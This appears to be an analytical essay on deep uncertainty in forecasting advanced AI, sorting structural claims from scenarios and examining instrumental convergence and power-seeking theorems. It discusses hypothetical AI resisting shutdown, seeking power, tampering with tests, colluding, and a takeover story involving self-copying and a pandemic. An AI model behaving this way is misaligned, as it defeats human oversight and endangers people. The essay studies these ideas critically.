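# Which claims about advanced AI survive deep uncertainty about the future

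## Deep uncertainty and the claims it puts in doubt

Predictions about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) differ in how much a person must know about the future to believe them. One prediction is that AI will automate AI research in 2027, taking over from the human researchers who now direct the design and testing of new AI systems. For that to happen, funding has to continue, chips have to arrive on time, present methods have to keep working, and governments must not interfere. Another prediction is that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. The argument for it is roughly that a system that no longer runs can do nothing further towards its goal. This argument doesn't depend on the year or on which country builds the system.

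Somebody wholly ignorant of the future has no grounds for believing the prediction about 2027, but may have grounds for believing the one about shutdown. Only "may", because an argument can be general and still be bad. This one assumes that the AI has goals in some meaningful sense, that it can foresee the shutdown, and that its goal is not one that shutdown would serve. A prediction that depends on particular dates, actors, technologies or a particular order of events is a scenario-specific claim. A structural claim is one that its proponents expect to hold across a wide, stated range of possible futures because of some general mechanism. (Telling them apart takes more care than this easy pair suggests.)

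A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. For a climber who takes an office job to pay for expeditions, the salary is an instrumental goal. Avoiding shutdown would be an instrumental goal for most AIs. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to have and act on the goals their developers intend; a misaligned system has or acts on other goals. Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Much of the worry about AI concerns a misaligned superintelligence, which people might be unable to correct or stop.

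### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Some kinds of uncertainty about the future make predictions less reliable than others do. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) drew the classic distinction between two kinds, and used the word "risk" for the kind that someone can measure. We can calculate the odds for a perfect die, but in other cases we have to estimate them from experience. A champagne producer cannot say which bottles will burst, but knows roughly what share will, and treats the loss as a fixed cost like labour or materials. Fire insurance applies the same principle by pooling many buildings, because one owner has too few.

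Knightian uncertainty begins where no such pool of similar cases exists. Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer estimates the result as well as possible, but the situation is so nearly unique that no table of past cases can show how often such an estimate is wrong. In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) wrote "We simply do not know" about the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years' time and the obsolescence of a new invention. He did not include roulette among such matters, and he thought the weather only moderately uncertain.

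Deep uncertainty is wider again. The standard definition comes from Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study of long-range policy for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In their definition, analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

1. the conceptual models that describe how the main forces shaping the future relate to one another;
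2. the probability distributions for the key variables and parameters in those models;
3. how to value the alternative outcomes.

The study's main worked example is global sustainable development, but it uses climate policy to show the difficulties with ordinary decision analysis. Analysts have to model the economy and the climate together for a century or more, and no test can establish what such a model ought to contain. The parties to the decision also value the outcomes differently, and Lempert and colleagues expect each party to pick the probabilities that support the position it already holds, on ideological, financial or other grounds. They allow that researchers might agree closely enough on how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases to convince any reasonable party, but they see no prospect of similar agreement on how likely new technology is to make emission cuts much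 cheaper. AI forecasters face the same difficulty, because nearly every parameter they care about is a guess about new technology.

Definitions of deep uncertainty vary. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), a study of climate-economy models, defines it only in terms of the model and its inputs, leaving out values, and notes that parallel literatures call the same thing Knightian uncertainty or ambiguity. It is still worth distinguishing Knightian uncertainty from disagreement over values, because knowing the probabilities would resolve the first but not the second.

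An obvious objection is that people can always assign odds. Someone who can do no better may give each of *n* possible outcomes a probability of 1/*n*. Knight partly concedes this. Someone who must bet on an urn with unknown numbers of red and black balls has to treat the chances as even, and Knight grants that for a single decision, taken in isolation, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable.

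The trouble is that the answer depends on how one lists the outcomes. "AI automates AI research in 2027, or it does not" gives a probability of one half. List instead each year from 2027 to 2046, plus "later or never", and the same rule gives 1/21, or just under 5%. Pure ignorance offers no reason to prefer either list. So a number is always available, but under deep uncertainty other people have no particular reason to accept it, and whoever wants a high or a low figure can choose the list to suit. (Rules for deciding without agreed odds do exist, and they have problems of their own.)

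### Levels of uncertainty

*Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes three levels of uncertainty between perfect knowledge and total ignorance. Under statistical uncertainty, people can describe what they do not know in statistical terms. Under scenario uncertainty, they can list a range of possible outcomes but understand the mechanisms too poorly to give any of them a probability. Under recognised ignorance, even the scientific basis for drawing up scenarios is weak. *Deep Uncertainty* (Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, 2013) divides the same range into five levels, which the table lists beside some questions about AI.

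| Level | What people know | A question about AI at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A clear enough future | They are not certain, but are unwilling or unable to measure the doubt | Will today's chatbots still be running next week? |
| 2. Alternate futures with probabilities | They can describe the uncertainty statistically | How often will a given model fail a fixed test over a thousand runs? |
| 3. Alternate futures with ranking | They can say which futures are likelier, without numbers | Will spending on AI hardware next year grow, or fall by half? |
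| 4. Multiplicity of futures | They can list plausible futures, but cannot rank them or cannot agree on a ranking | When will AI automate AI research? |
| 5. Unknown future | They know only that they do not know | Which effects of AI has nobody thought of yet? |

Deep uncertainty covers levels 4 and 5. Assigning a level to a question about AI is partly a matter of judgement. For example, a reader who trusts forecasting tournaments would move the question about automated research to level 3, perhaps even level 2.

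The level of uncertainty affects how people can plan. Walker and colleagues borrow a comparison between Captain Cook, who could chart a course around the globe years in advance, and Lewis and Clark, who set out across the unexplored American West expecting forks in the road but not knowing where they would be. They also warn that research does not always reduce uncertainty, since it can reveal that a process is more complicated than people thought.

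Questions about the same subject can fall at different levels, and AI is a good example. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) points to the "scaling laws" of model training. As developers increase a model's size, data and computing power, its training loss (a measure of how badly it predicts the data) falls along a regular curve, a power law. Predicting that loss is close to a level 2 question. The finished model's abilities are much harder to foresee. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI built in 2020, had much the same structure as earlier models and was mainly larger, yet it could pick up new tasks from a handful of examples. Reading a date for automated research straight off a scaling curve ignores this difference between predicting loss and predicting abilities, as does treating everything about AI as equally unknowable.

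### Why AI is a case of deep uncertainty

The technology changes while people are forecasting it. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems on which AI models had scored about 2%, and the mathematician Terence Tao expected its problems to "resist AIs for several years at least". Kolt and colleagues recount that OpenAI's o3 model then solved more than 25% of them. That is only about a quarter of the problems, but the jump came far sooner than Tao, one of the people best placed to judge, had thought likely.

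Surveys show the same instability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), another RAND study, reports that the median date researchers gave for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two large surveys a year apart. For the full automation of labour, the date moved from 2164 to 2116. Part of this shift may come from researchers learning from evidence. Prediction markets and models that project from computing power have also moved towards earlier dates, and Sarma and colleagues count the agreement in direction as real evidence. The dates themselves are less reliable, because changing the wording of a question, with the definition held fixed, can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

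AI also has no close precedent, so forecasters cannot use Knight's remedy of grouping similar cases. As Knight says, one can always form a group by defining similarity more loosely, and people do compare AI with the steam engine, electricity or nuclear weapons. But each comparison suggests different odds, and no record of past cases shows which to trust. Forecasters cannot rely on their own track record yet either, because too few forecasts of advanced AI can be checked.

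Forecasts can also change what they predict. Algorithms that predict house prices can move those prices, which researchers call performative prediction. People can also act to falsify a forecast. Critics of World3, the computer model behind the 1972 study *The Limits to Growth*, complained that it underestimated human foresight, since people who see a collapse coming may slow their growth in time to avoid it. A widely believed forecast that AI will automate AI research in 2027 could attract investment that brings the date forward or prompt regulation that delays it, and the forecaster cannot reliably tell which. Structural claims can be affected too. If developers come to believe that AIs tend to have a reason to avoid shutdown, they may put more effort into building ones that accept it, and the claim would then describe fewer of the systems in use.

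All three parts of the definition by Lempert and colleagues apply here. On models and probabilities, Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they use to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Much of it remains when the definition is fixed. On values, they observe that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast and still disagree about how much security risk a given amount of innovation is worth.

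People in late 2026 have some evidence to go on. AI systems now work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. At the leading companies, they write most of the code and do a growing share of the research. Language models also did the main drafting of the RAND study by Sarma and colleagues, while human researchers directed, checked and revised the work. Methods for aligning and monitoring these systems remain imperfect. AI research is already partly automated, which makes a forecast for 2027 much less strange than it would have been in 2020. But the year is still uncertain, as is how much of the work people will still be doing.

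That leaves three questions. The first is which claims about AI are really general, since a story about particular companies and a particular technology can easily be passed off as a law by leaving out the dates. The second is whether the general claims have held up, both as arguments and against the behaviour of real AI systems, and whether they have done better than forecasts with dates and numbers. The third is how far planners can rely on general claims. Sarma and colleagues want governments to ask how to prepare for a range of possible futures instead of asking when AGI will arrive, while Kolt and colleagues warn that by the time anyone properly understands what AI systems can do, it may be too late to intervene effectively. If both are right, planners will have to act on claims that fall well short of a forecast.

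## How to tell a structural claim from a scenario

A story without dates can still be specific. Suppose someone predicts that a leading company will build a superintelligence in secret, that the system will copy itself onto outside computers, and that nobody will notice until it is too late. The prediction contains no year or names, but it still depends on one company being well ahead, the project staying secret, and security being poor. If any of these conditions fails, there is much less reason to believe the rest of the prediction.

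A structural claim needs three parts: a mechanism, the range of futures in which that mechanism should operate, and some observation that would refute the claim. Take the claim that AIs tend to avoid being switched off. The mechanism is that a stopped system cannot pursue its goal, and the range is every future with AIs that have goals, can foresee a shutdown and would lose by it. To refute the claim, researchers could build many such systems with widely different goals, give them no training about shutdown, and find that they hardly ever try to avoid it. (Strictly, this would show that the AIs do not act on a reason to avoid shutdown. They might still have one. People who worry about shutdown usually mean both.)

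### Patterns, floods and models

In his Nobel lecture in economics, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), Hayek imagined a ball game between a few players of about equal skill. Predicting the result would require tracking each player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles throughout the game, which nobody can do. But a spectator who knows the rules of various games can soon tell which one is being played and what sorts of action to expect. Hayek called this a pattern prediction and thought economists could often do no better. They can state the conditions under which supply will match demand, but not the prices at which it will do so, because those depend on facts scattered among everybody in the market.

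Hayek insisted that pattern predictions can turn out to be false. He attributed unemployment to distorted prices and wages, and accepted that this theory would be false if a general rise in wages did not lead to unemployment when the money supply was constant.

*Lesser degrees of explanation* (2015), a study of Hayek's method, adds that the theory itself may be incomplete, so that even somebody with all the facts could not derive the outcome. AI forecasters face this problem too, because developers have every number inside their own models and still cannot work out from those numbers what a model will do.

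Business planners developed a similar idea separately. Pierre Wack, who ran the business environment planning division at the oil company Shell, recounts in *Scenarios* (1985) that the planners learned to look for "predetermined elements", events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later and Benares two days after that.

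Shell's planners concluded that the oil market would turn from favouring buyers to favouring sellers, and that only something close to a sustained worldwide depression could hold demand down enough to prevent large price rises. In all four of their early scenarios, Iran's reserves would fall quickly relative to its output, so they expected Iran to stop expanding production and push for higher prices. Shell was ready for the oil crisis but expected it later, because all four scenarios had the producer governments raising their take at a renegotiation due in 1975, and the crisis came in 1973.

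A predetermined element is not quite a structural claim, because it depends on a particular event, such as rainfall, having already happened. An AI equivalent might be a data centre already under construction, from which we can infer a fair amount about the next two years but very little about the next twenty. Wack also warned that there are seldom enough predetermined elements to support a single forecast.

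In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the biologist Richard Levins considered how to trust a model known to be false in its details. He argued that no manageable model can be as general, realistic and precise as one would like all at once. He chose to give up precision, so he stated predictions as inequalities, for example that there is more of something in the tropics than in temperate regions, without saying how much more. To check that a result did not come from a convenient simplification, he treated the same problem with several models that shared one biological assumption but simplified everything else differently. If the models agreed, he called the result a robust theorem.

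Levins also gave an example of a result that is not robust. In the standard equation for population growth, dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, x is the size of the population, r is its natural rate of increase and K is the number that the environment can support. From this equation one can derive the theorem that species with a high r have smaller populations on average. But if outside predators also remove a share p of the population, the equation becomes dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K − px. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r), so species with a higher r have larger populations instead.

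A sturdier result concerns pesticides. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, sets out the usual model, with V for the number of prey and P for the number of predators:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, m the death rate of the predators, a the rate of attack and b the efficiency with which predators turn food into offspring. Both populations hold steady when the number of prey is V = m/(ab) and the number of predators is P = r/a. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so the number of prey goes up and the number of predators goes down. This hurts a farmer whose pest is the prey. The same result appears in many other models in which predators reduce prey and prey sustain predators. It has all three parts of a structural claim, since anyone can test it by spraying a field and counting both species.

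Agreement among models may not be evidence about the world. In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, Orzack and Sober (1993) objected that models may agree only because they share an assumption, and that if the assumption is false, their agreement provides no evidence. According to Bycroft's *Going Outside the Model* (2010), they concluded that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition".

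Harris illustrates the objection with bathroom scales. If several scales from different makers all show 300 pounds, the person standing on them almost certainly weighs 300 pounds, because that weight pushes each dial to the same place. Nothing comparable pushes several false models towards the truth. Harris seems right about this. Comparing models does usefully show which assumptions a result can do without, but the assumptions it needs still require evidence from outside the models. For example, arguments from decision theory, evolution and experience with game-playing programs all support worrying about AI. If they all depend on the assumption that an advanced AI will pursue its goals consistently, their agreement does not support that assumption.

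### The argument from easy calls

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, divides predictions into "hard calls" and "easy calls". In a passage quoted in Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, they give two examples. Nobody can predict which numbers a lottery will draw, but someone who buys a single ticket will not win, and nobody can predict where each molecule of an ice cube will end up in a glass of hot water, but the ice will melt. In both cases, uncertainty about the details leads to a confident prediction about the result. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the date of superintelligence as a hard call, and the prediction that it would kill everyone, if built with anything like present methods and understanding, as an easy one.

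Both examples have a known distribution over the possible cases. A lottery that draws six numbers from 49 has 13,983,816 possible results, and the organisers build the machine so that each is equally likely. For the ice, physics gives a way to weigh the possible arrangements of molecules, and the ice melts in almost all of them. Not knowing the details does no harm because the proportions are known.

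Counting cannot establish the proportions of different kinds of possible AI minds because the answer depends on how one draws up the list. It could not settle the odds on automated research in 2027 for the same reason. The blogger segyges, in *counting arguments and ai*, makes a related objection to arguments that count possible designs as if each were unrelated to the rest. In biology, things that work tend to resemble other things that work. Hands and feet have basically the same bones, and the proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% similar. A trained AI is likewise not a random draw from every mind that could exist. This is somewhat reassuring, but an AI could resemble other working systems without wanting what people want.

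Hayek's lecture helps explain where the ice cube analogy fails. Statistics can replace knowledge of the individual parts when only the parts' properties and relative numbers matter, as with molecules in a glass. Following the mathematician Warren Weaver, Hayek called this unorganised complexity. In organised complexity, the result also depends on how the parts connect, so statistics are not enough. Hayek had markets in mind, but a neural network with hundreds of billions of connections is surely also a case of organised complexity.

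Yudkowsky and Soares support their counting argument with a comparison to evolution. Developers grow AI systems by adjusting numbers automatically, they argue, without understanding the mind that results. Natural selection similarly favoured creatures that survived and reproduced, yet it produced creatures that crave ice cream. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, replies that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, try out awkward test cases and make changes. The comparison gives a reason to expect surprises, but we cannot tell from one past case, produced by a different process, how often AI training will go wrong or how badly.

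Some of the book's other easy calls are better models for an argument about AI. Quirk searched the text for that phrase and found, among others, the prediction in 1975 that future chess programs would not throw away their queens. This prediction didn't require a list of the possible chess programs, which nobody could have made. A program that gave up its queen for nothing would lose to one that didn't, and programmers keep the programs that win. The claim that a superintelligence *could* defeat humanity is somewhat similar, because a chess player can be sure of losing to a far stronger program without foreseeing any of its moves.

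The missing distribution matters when we ask whether a superintelligence *would* want to defeat humanity. Quirk accepts that AI will greatly exceed human abilities and could defeat humanity, but is less persuaded that it would choose to, or that it would refuse to serve its creators. Quirk still wants to stop AI development, because even a 10% risk is too much. The book also includes an easy prediction that failed. Anyone would have expected Vesna Vulović to die when her plane crashed in 1972, but she survived.

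### Steps and routes

Sceptics about AI risk and people who worry more about it can reach very different estimates without either side making an arithmetic mistake. Sceptics tend to break the case for worry into steps that must all hold. If there are ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of holding, the chance that they all hold is 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 11%. Those who are more worried tend to list routes to disaster, any one of which would be enough. If there are five independent routes, each with a 20% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that none does is 0.8 to the power of 5, or about 33%, which leaves about a 67% chance of disaster.

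Both figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose instead that the steps all depend on how hard alignment is, and that it is equally likely to be hard or easy. Each step has a 95% chance of holding if alignment is hard and a 65% chance if it is easy. The average is still 80% per step, but the chance that all ten hold rises to about 31%. If the routes depend on alignment in the same way, and each has a 35% chance of succeeding if it is hard and a 5% chance if it is easy, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 56%.

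| How the parts are related | Ten steps at 80%, all needed | Five routes at 20%, one enough |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 11% | 67% |
| One shared cause, as above | 31% | 56% |
| All hold or fail together | 80% | 20% |

Positive correlation makes a long chain of steps more credible and a long list of routes less credible. Negative correlation has the opposite effect. If the five routes exclude one another, for example, their chances add up to 100%.

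Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps is valid if each one is the chance that the step holds given that all the earlier steps hold. People find these probabilities hard to judge. Someone who habitually gives 80% to anything plausible will get 33% if they split an argument into five steps, but 11% if they split the same argument into ten. Lists of routes to an outcome have the opposite problem, because describing the same attack twice makes the list longer and can make the outcome seem more likely than it is.

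Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story in which an AI named Sable steals a copy of itself, gets into biological laboratories, starts a pandemic and eventually builds microscopic self-replicating factories. As a forecast, the story is unlikely because every step has to happen. Quirk worries that readers who quibble with the details will think they have refuted the thesis, when a superintelligence would have many routes to victory and would need only one. That is a fair warning, but the routes are not independent. Kraus suggests having cheap, fast language models read an AI's memories, outputs and emails for signs of malice. If such a monitor worked, it would obstruct most of the routes at once.

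All the routes also depend on the AI being misaligned. If the chance of misalignment is 50%, and the five routes have the odds given above when the AI is misaligned, the total chance is about 34%, and adding more routes can't raise it above 50%.

### Two claims about goals

The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named, holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Yudkowsky and Soares describe intelligence as skill at predicting the world and steering it towards some outcome, and that skill does not determine which outcome. For example, if a programmer reverses the sign of the score that a chess engine tries to maximise, the engine will use the same search ability to lose as quickly as possible.

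The usual objection to the orthogonality thesis is that an intelligent being would discover what is morally right and be moved by it. This assumes that there are moral truths to discover and that knowing them is enough to motivate any mind. A defender of the thesis can accept the first assumption but reject the second. The thesis also has trivial exceptions, such as the goal of being stupid, which a capable agent would not keep for long.

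The orthogonality thesis holds up well, partly because it is so weak. It is only the claim that a brilliant AI could have either a terrible goal or a kind one. How often training produces either is a different question, so the thesis doesn't show that a terrible goal is likely.

A claim that does bear on training is that AI systems exploit imperfect training targets. Developers cannot score a system directly on what they want, so they score it on something they can measure, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether a human rater likes an answer. Training then strengthens whatever raises the score. A coding system may raise it by writing better code, but also by tampering with the tests. (Ice cream illustrates a neighbouring problem, in which a taste that served its purpose in one environment persists in another where it does not.)

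A simple model shows the effect of more powerful optimisation. Suppose each candidate behaviour's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation one. On average, half of any candidate's score is then error. The best-scoring of ten candidates has an expected score of about 2.2 and an expected true quality of about 1.1. For the best-scoring of a million, these are about 6.9 and 3.4. The larger search finds a better behaviour, but it also triples the expected gap between score and true quality.

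How much the gap between score and quality matters depends on the errors in the score. If very large errors are much more common than very large differences in quality, the top scores come almost entirely from error, and at the extreme the winner is no better than a candidate picked at random. The general part of the claim is that harder optimisation widens the gap. Whether this makes a product dangerous or just slightly worse than it looks depends on the particular score and how quickly people notice and fix its faults.

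### Sorting eight claims

Most well-known claims about advanced AI can likewise be split into a general direction and a specific size or date. In the table, takeoff speed means how long it takes to get from AI that is roughly as capable as people to superintelligence.

| Claim | General part | Part that depends on the case | What would count against the general part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival dates (scenario-specific) | People sooner or later build what physics permits and customers will pay for | The year | Decades of well-funded work with no further gain in ability |
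| Takeoff speed (mostly scenario-specific) | AI that does AI research speeds that research up | Weeks or decades; smooth or sudden | AI does most of the research, and progress is no faster for it |
| A single dominant AI (mostly scenario-specific) | A lead in AI helps its owner to extend the lead | Whether anyone gets far enough ahead | Leaders keep losing their lead, even once AI does the research |
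| Orthogonality (structural) | High intelligence can go with almost any final goal | Which goals training actually produces | Above some level of ability, systems cannot hold certain goals |
| Exploitation of imperfect training targets (structural) | Harder optimisation of a flawed score widens the gap between score and intention | How often, and with what harm | Stronger systems exploit the same unrepaired flaws less |
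| Instrumental convergence (structural, with conditions) | Agents with very different final goals have reason to want survival and resources | How strongly a given system acts on this | Capable agents with varied long-term goals show no such tendency |
| Competitive pressure (structural, with conditions) | A close rival makes caution more costly | How much safety work a developer cuts | Developers in close races spend as much on safety as those without rivals |
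| Human extinction (several claims joined together) | A misaligned AI far more capable than people could take control from them | Whether it does, and whether anyone survives | People reliably keep control of misaligned systems that outperform them |

The conditions on instrumental convergence are the subject of mathematical theorems about power, and those on competitive pressure of economic models of races.

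Whether claims about takeoff speed and a single dominant AI are structural or belong to a scenario is debatable. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sharp break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first one strong enough to win. Kraus finds no clear reason in their book to expect such a clean break, and adds that by the time a full superintelligence exists, there may be billions of other highly capable AI agents, some of which might resist it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the agents could collude with one another and leave people out. Each side describes a mechanism, but the outcome depends on quantities that neither can provide, such as how much one improvement speeds up the next.

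The claim that AI will cause human extinction is the hardest to separate into a structural claim and a scenario. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's one easy prediction is that people will by default lose control of superhuman AI. The title goes further and predicts that everyone dies, which follows from loss of control only if the AI also has no use for people, no wish to spare them and no opponent able to stop it. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review by a critic who agrees with about half of the book, counts three explicit premises and two unstated ones, and says the book proves a fair bit less than it states.

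The story's background assumptions are also part of the specific scenario. When Sable appears, it can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, yet its makers do no real safety testing and nobody blames an AI for the disasters that follow. Kraus called these assumptions unrealistic. If they are, the story is less plausible, but this barely weakens the claim that misaligned AI could take control.

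A general claim about the direction of an effect is usually easier to defend than specifics such as its size, but what to do about it often depends on those specifics. Somebody deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster needs to know roughly how likely and how bad it is, and "more capable systems exploit flawed scores more" gives neither estimate.

### Claims too vague to fail

A claim can survive every future because it says nothing that could turn out false. "AI will have large effects on society" will be true in any year. The claim in the first row of the table, that someone will "eventually" build superintelligence, is almost as hard to refute because it sets no deadline. Even the test given there works only if people who make the claim agree beforehand how many decades without superintelligence would refute it.

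Some harmless-looking phrases can also protect a claim from counterexamples. Someone who says "by default" can dismiss every case in which somebody took precautions, unless they specify which precautions count. Even for the result about pesticides, Harris finds it unclear how to read the principle with "all else equal" attached. "Sufficiently advanced" may be the most troublesome phrase in arguments about AI, because a believer can always reply that a well-behaved system was not advanced enough.

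Yudkowsky and Soares make a serious argument that engineers can test their ideas only while an AI is too weak to kill everyone, but need those ideas to keep it from ever trying once it could succeed. If they are right, the behaviour of today's systems, whether good or bad, is weak evidence about a superintelligence, and people cannot fairly cite the alarming experiments while dismissing the reassuring ones.

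People who make claims about advanced AI can commit themselves to nearer-term predictions. "Advanced AIs will resist shutdown" is vague. A more specific version is that, among models with the same kind of training and no special instruction about shutdown, the more capable ones will interfere with it more often on the same tests. That prediction could fail within a year. Its failure wouldn't settle what a superintelligence would do, but anyone who had relied on the general claim ought to be less sure of it.

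## Instrumental convergence: what the arguments prove

The prediction that advanced AIs will resist shutdown is one case of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental goals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a robot built to play chess. Unless its designers took special precautions, he wrote, the robot would resist attempts to turn it off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anybody's safety. It would do these things because they help it win at chess, even though nobody had programmed it to do them.

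*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) lists the drives that Omohundro expected AI systems to have: to improve themselves, be rational, preserve their utility functions (the measure of how much they want each outcome), avoid counterfeit utility, protect themselves, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. An AI falls for counterfeit utility if, for example, it edits its record of wins instead of winning. Omohundro called the drives "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", wording that has the same weakness as "by default".

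Most later writers quote the version in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom argues that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and resources. Later writers often group these together as power, because each makes an agent more able to get what it wants.

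Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, built the thesis into an argument with six premises about the years up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AIs that pursue goals.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the misaligned ones will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
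5. This will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and raised the estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. Instrumental convergence is the usual argument for premise 4. It also supports premise 3, because if power helps with nearly every goal, developers will struggle to find a useful goal that power doesn't help with.

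### From useful to catastrophic

Bostrom's "so" hides a good deal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people tend to run together:

- Usefulness: some things, such as survival and resources, would help with a wide range of final goals.
- Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic pursuit: they are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

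To infer that an agent will pursue something because it would be useful, we also need to know the downsides of pursuing it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, notes that a billion dollars would help with most people's ends, yet few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt takes years and usually fails. An AI whose only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to develop advanced technology first, since that would delay the milk. Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources easily, so the downsides would be small. Gallow answers that a downside is just something the agent doesn't want, so calling the downsides small already assumes something about its desires. This is right about distaste and wasted time, but seems less right about the risk of failure, which should fall as the agent's ability rises, whatever it wants.

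The claim that agents would pursue instrumental goals to the point of catastrophe needs still more support. Thorstad would find money useful and hopes to be paid every month, but wouldn't rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, out of concern for other people, fairness and the law. Agents can have several goals, and one goal can rule out an action that would serve another.

A rough inequality shows where each of these considerations enters. Suppose an AI could make a bid for control over people that would succeed with probability *p*. Let *G* be what it would gain from having control, *H* how much it minds people losing control, and *F* what it would lose if the bid failed, all measured on its own scale of value. A rational AI makes the attempt only if

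p(G − H) > (1 − p)F

Usefulness means that *G* is above zero for most goals. If *G* and *F* are both 10, the AI needs a better than even chance of success when *H* is zero, and a chance above 83% when *H* is 8. If *H* is 10 or more, no chance is high enough. An argument for catastrophic pursuit therefore has to establish something about *G*, *F*, *H* and the chance of success, but the formal work on instrumental convergence is mostly about *G*.

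### Counting branches

We can calculate how likely an AI is to prefer staying on without knowing its goals, if we assume its preferences are drawn at random. Suppose the AI can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose any one of three others. It cares only about which outcome results, and the draw produces no ties and favours none of the four outcomes. Each outcome is then the AI's favourite with probability 1/4, so the probability that it must stay on to get its favourite is 3/4. If staying on gives it a choice of *n* outcomes, the probability is n/(n + 1).

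This AI does not value survival for its own sake. It would prefer shutdown to any single alternative half the time, but it chooses shutdown only if it prefers it to all three. The odds favor staying on because the AI can then choose among those three. If staying on led to one of them at random, the AI would compare shutdown with their average and, if we draw each value independently from the same symmetric distribution, would prefer shutdown half the time.

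Developers don't draw an AI's preferences at random. Suppose they train it to favour shutdown. Two simple models of how that training works lead to very different results. In one, training makes shutdown nine times as likely to be the AI's favourite as any other single outcome. In the other, training makes shutdown the favourite nine times in ten and has no effect the rest of the time.

| How preferences arise | Chance of avoiding shutdown, 3 other outcomes | Chance of avoiding shutdown, 1,000 other outcomes |
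|---|---|---|
| At random | 75% | 99.9% |
| Shutdown nine times as likely as each other outcome | 25% | 99.1% |
| Training succeeds nine times in ten | 7.5% | 10% |

If training weighs outcomes one at a time, a large enough number of alternatives overwhelms it. If training instead succeeds or fails as a whole, the number of alternatives hardly matters, and the chance that the AI avoids shutdown can never exceed the chance that training fails. The first model might suit a developer who penalises bad behaviours one by one and leaves the rest alone, while the second suits an AI that has learned a general willingness to accept correction. We cannot determine which model describes a real system by counting outcomes.

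### The theorems about power

The best-known formal results generalise the 3/4 example. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from rewards. Such a process has finite sets of states and actions, and each action moves the agent to a new state with known probabilities. A reward function gives every state a number, and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An optimal policy is a rule for acting that collects as much discounted reward as possible.

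Their proofs work by swapping rewards. If shutdown is worth 4 and the three other outcomes are worth 3, 2 and 1, the agent prefers shutdown. If shutdown swaps rewards with any other outcome, the agent prefers to stay on. There are 24 ways to assign these four rewards to the four outcomes, and the agent prefers shutdown in six of them and staying on in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved that something similar holds much more widely. Roughly, if the possibilities that follow one action include a relabelled copy of those that follow another, then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the first action as favour the second.

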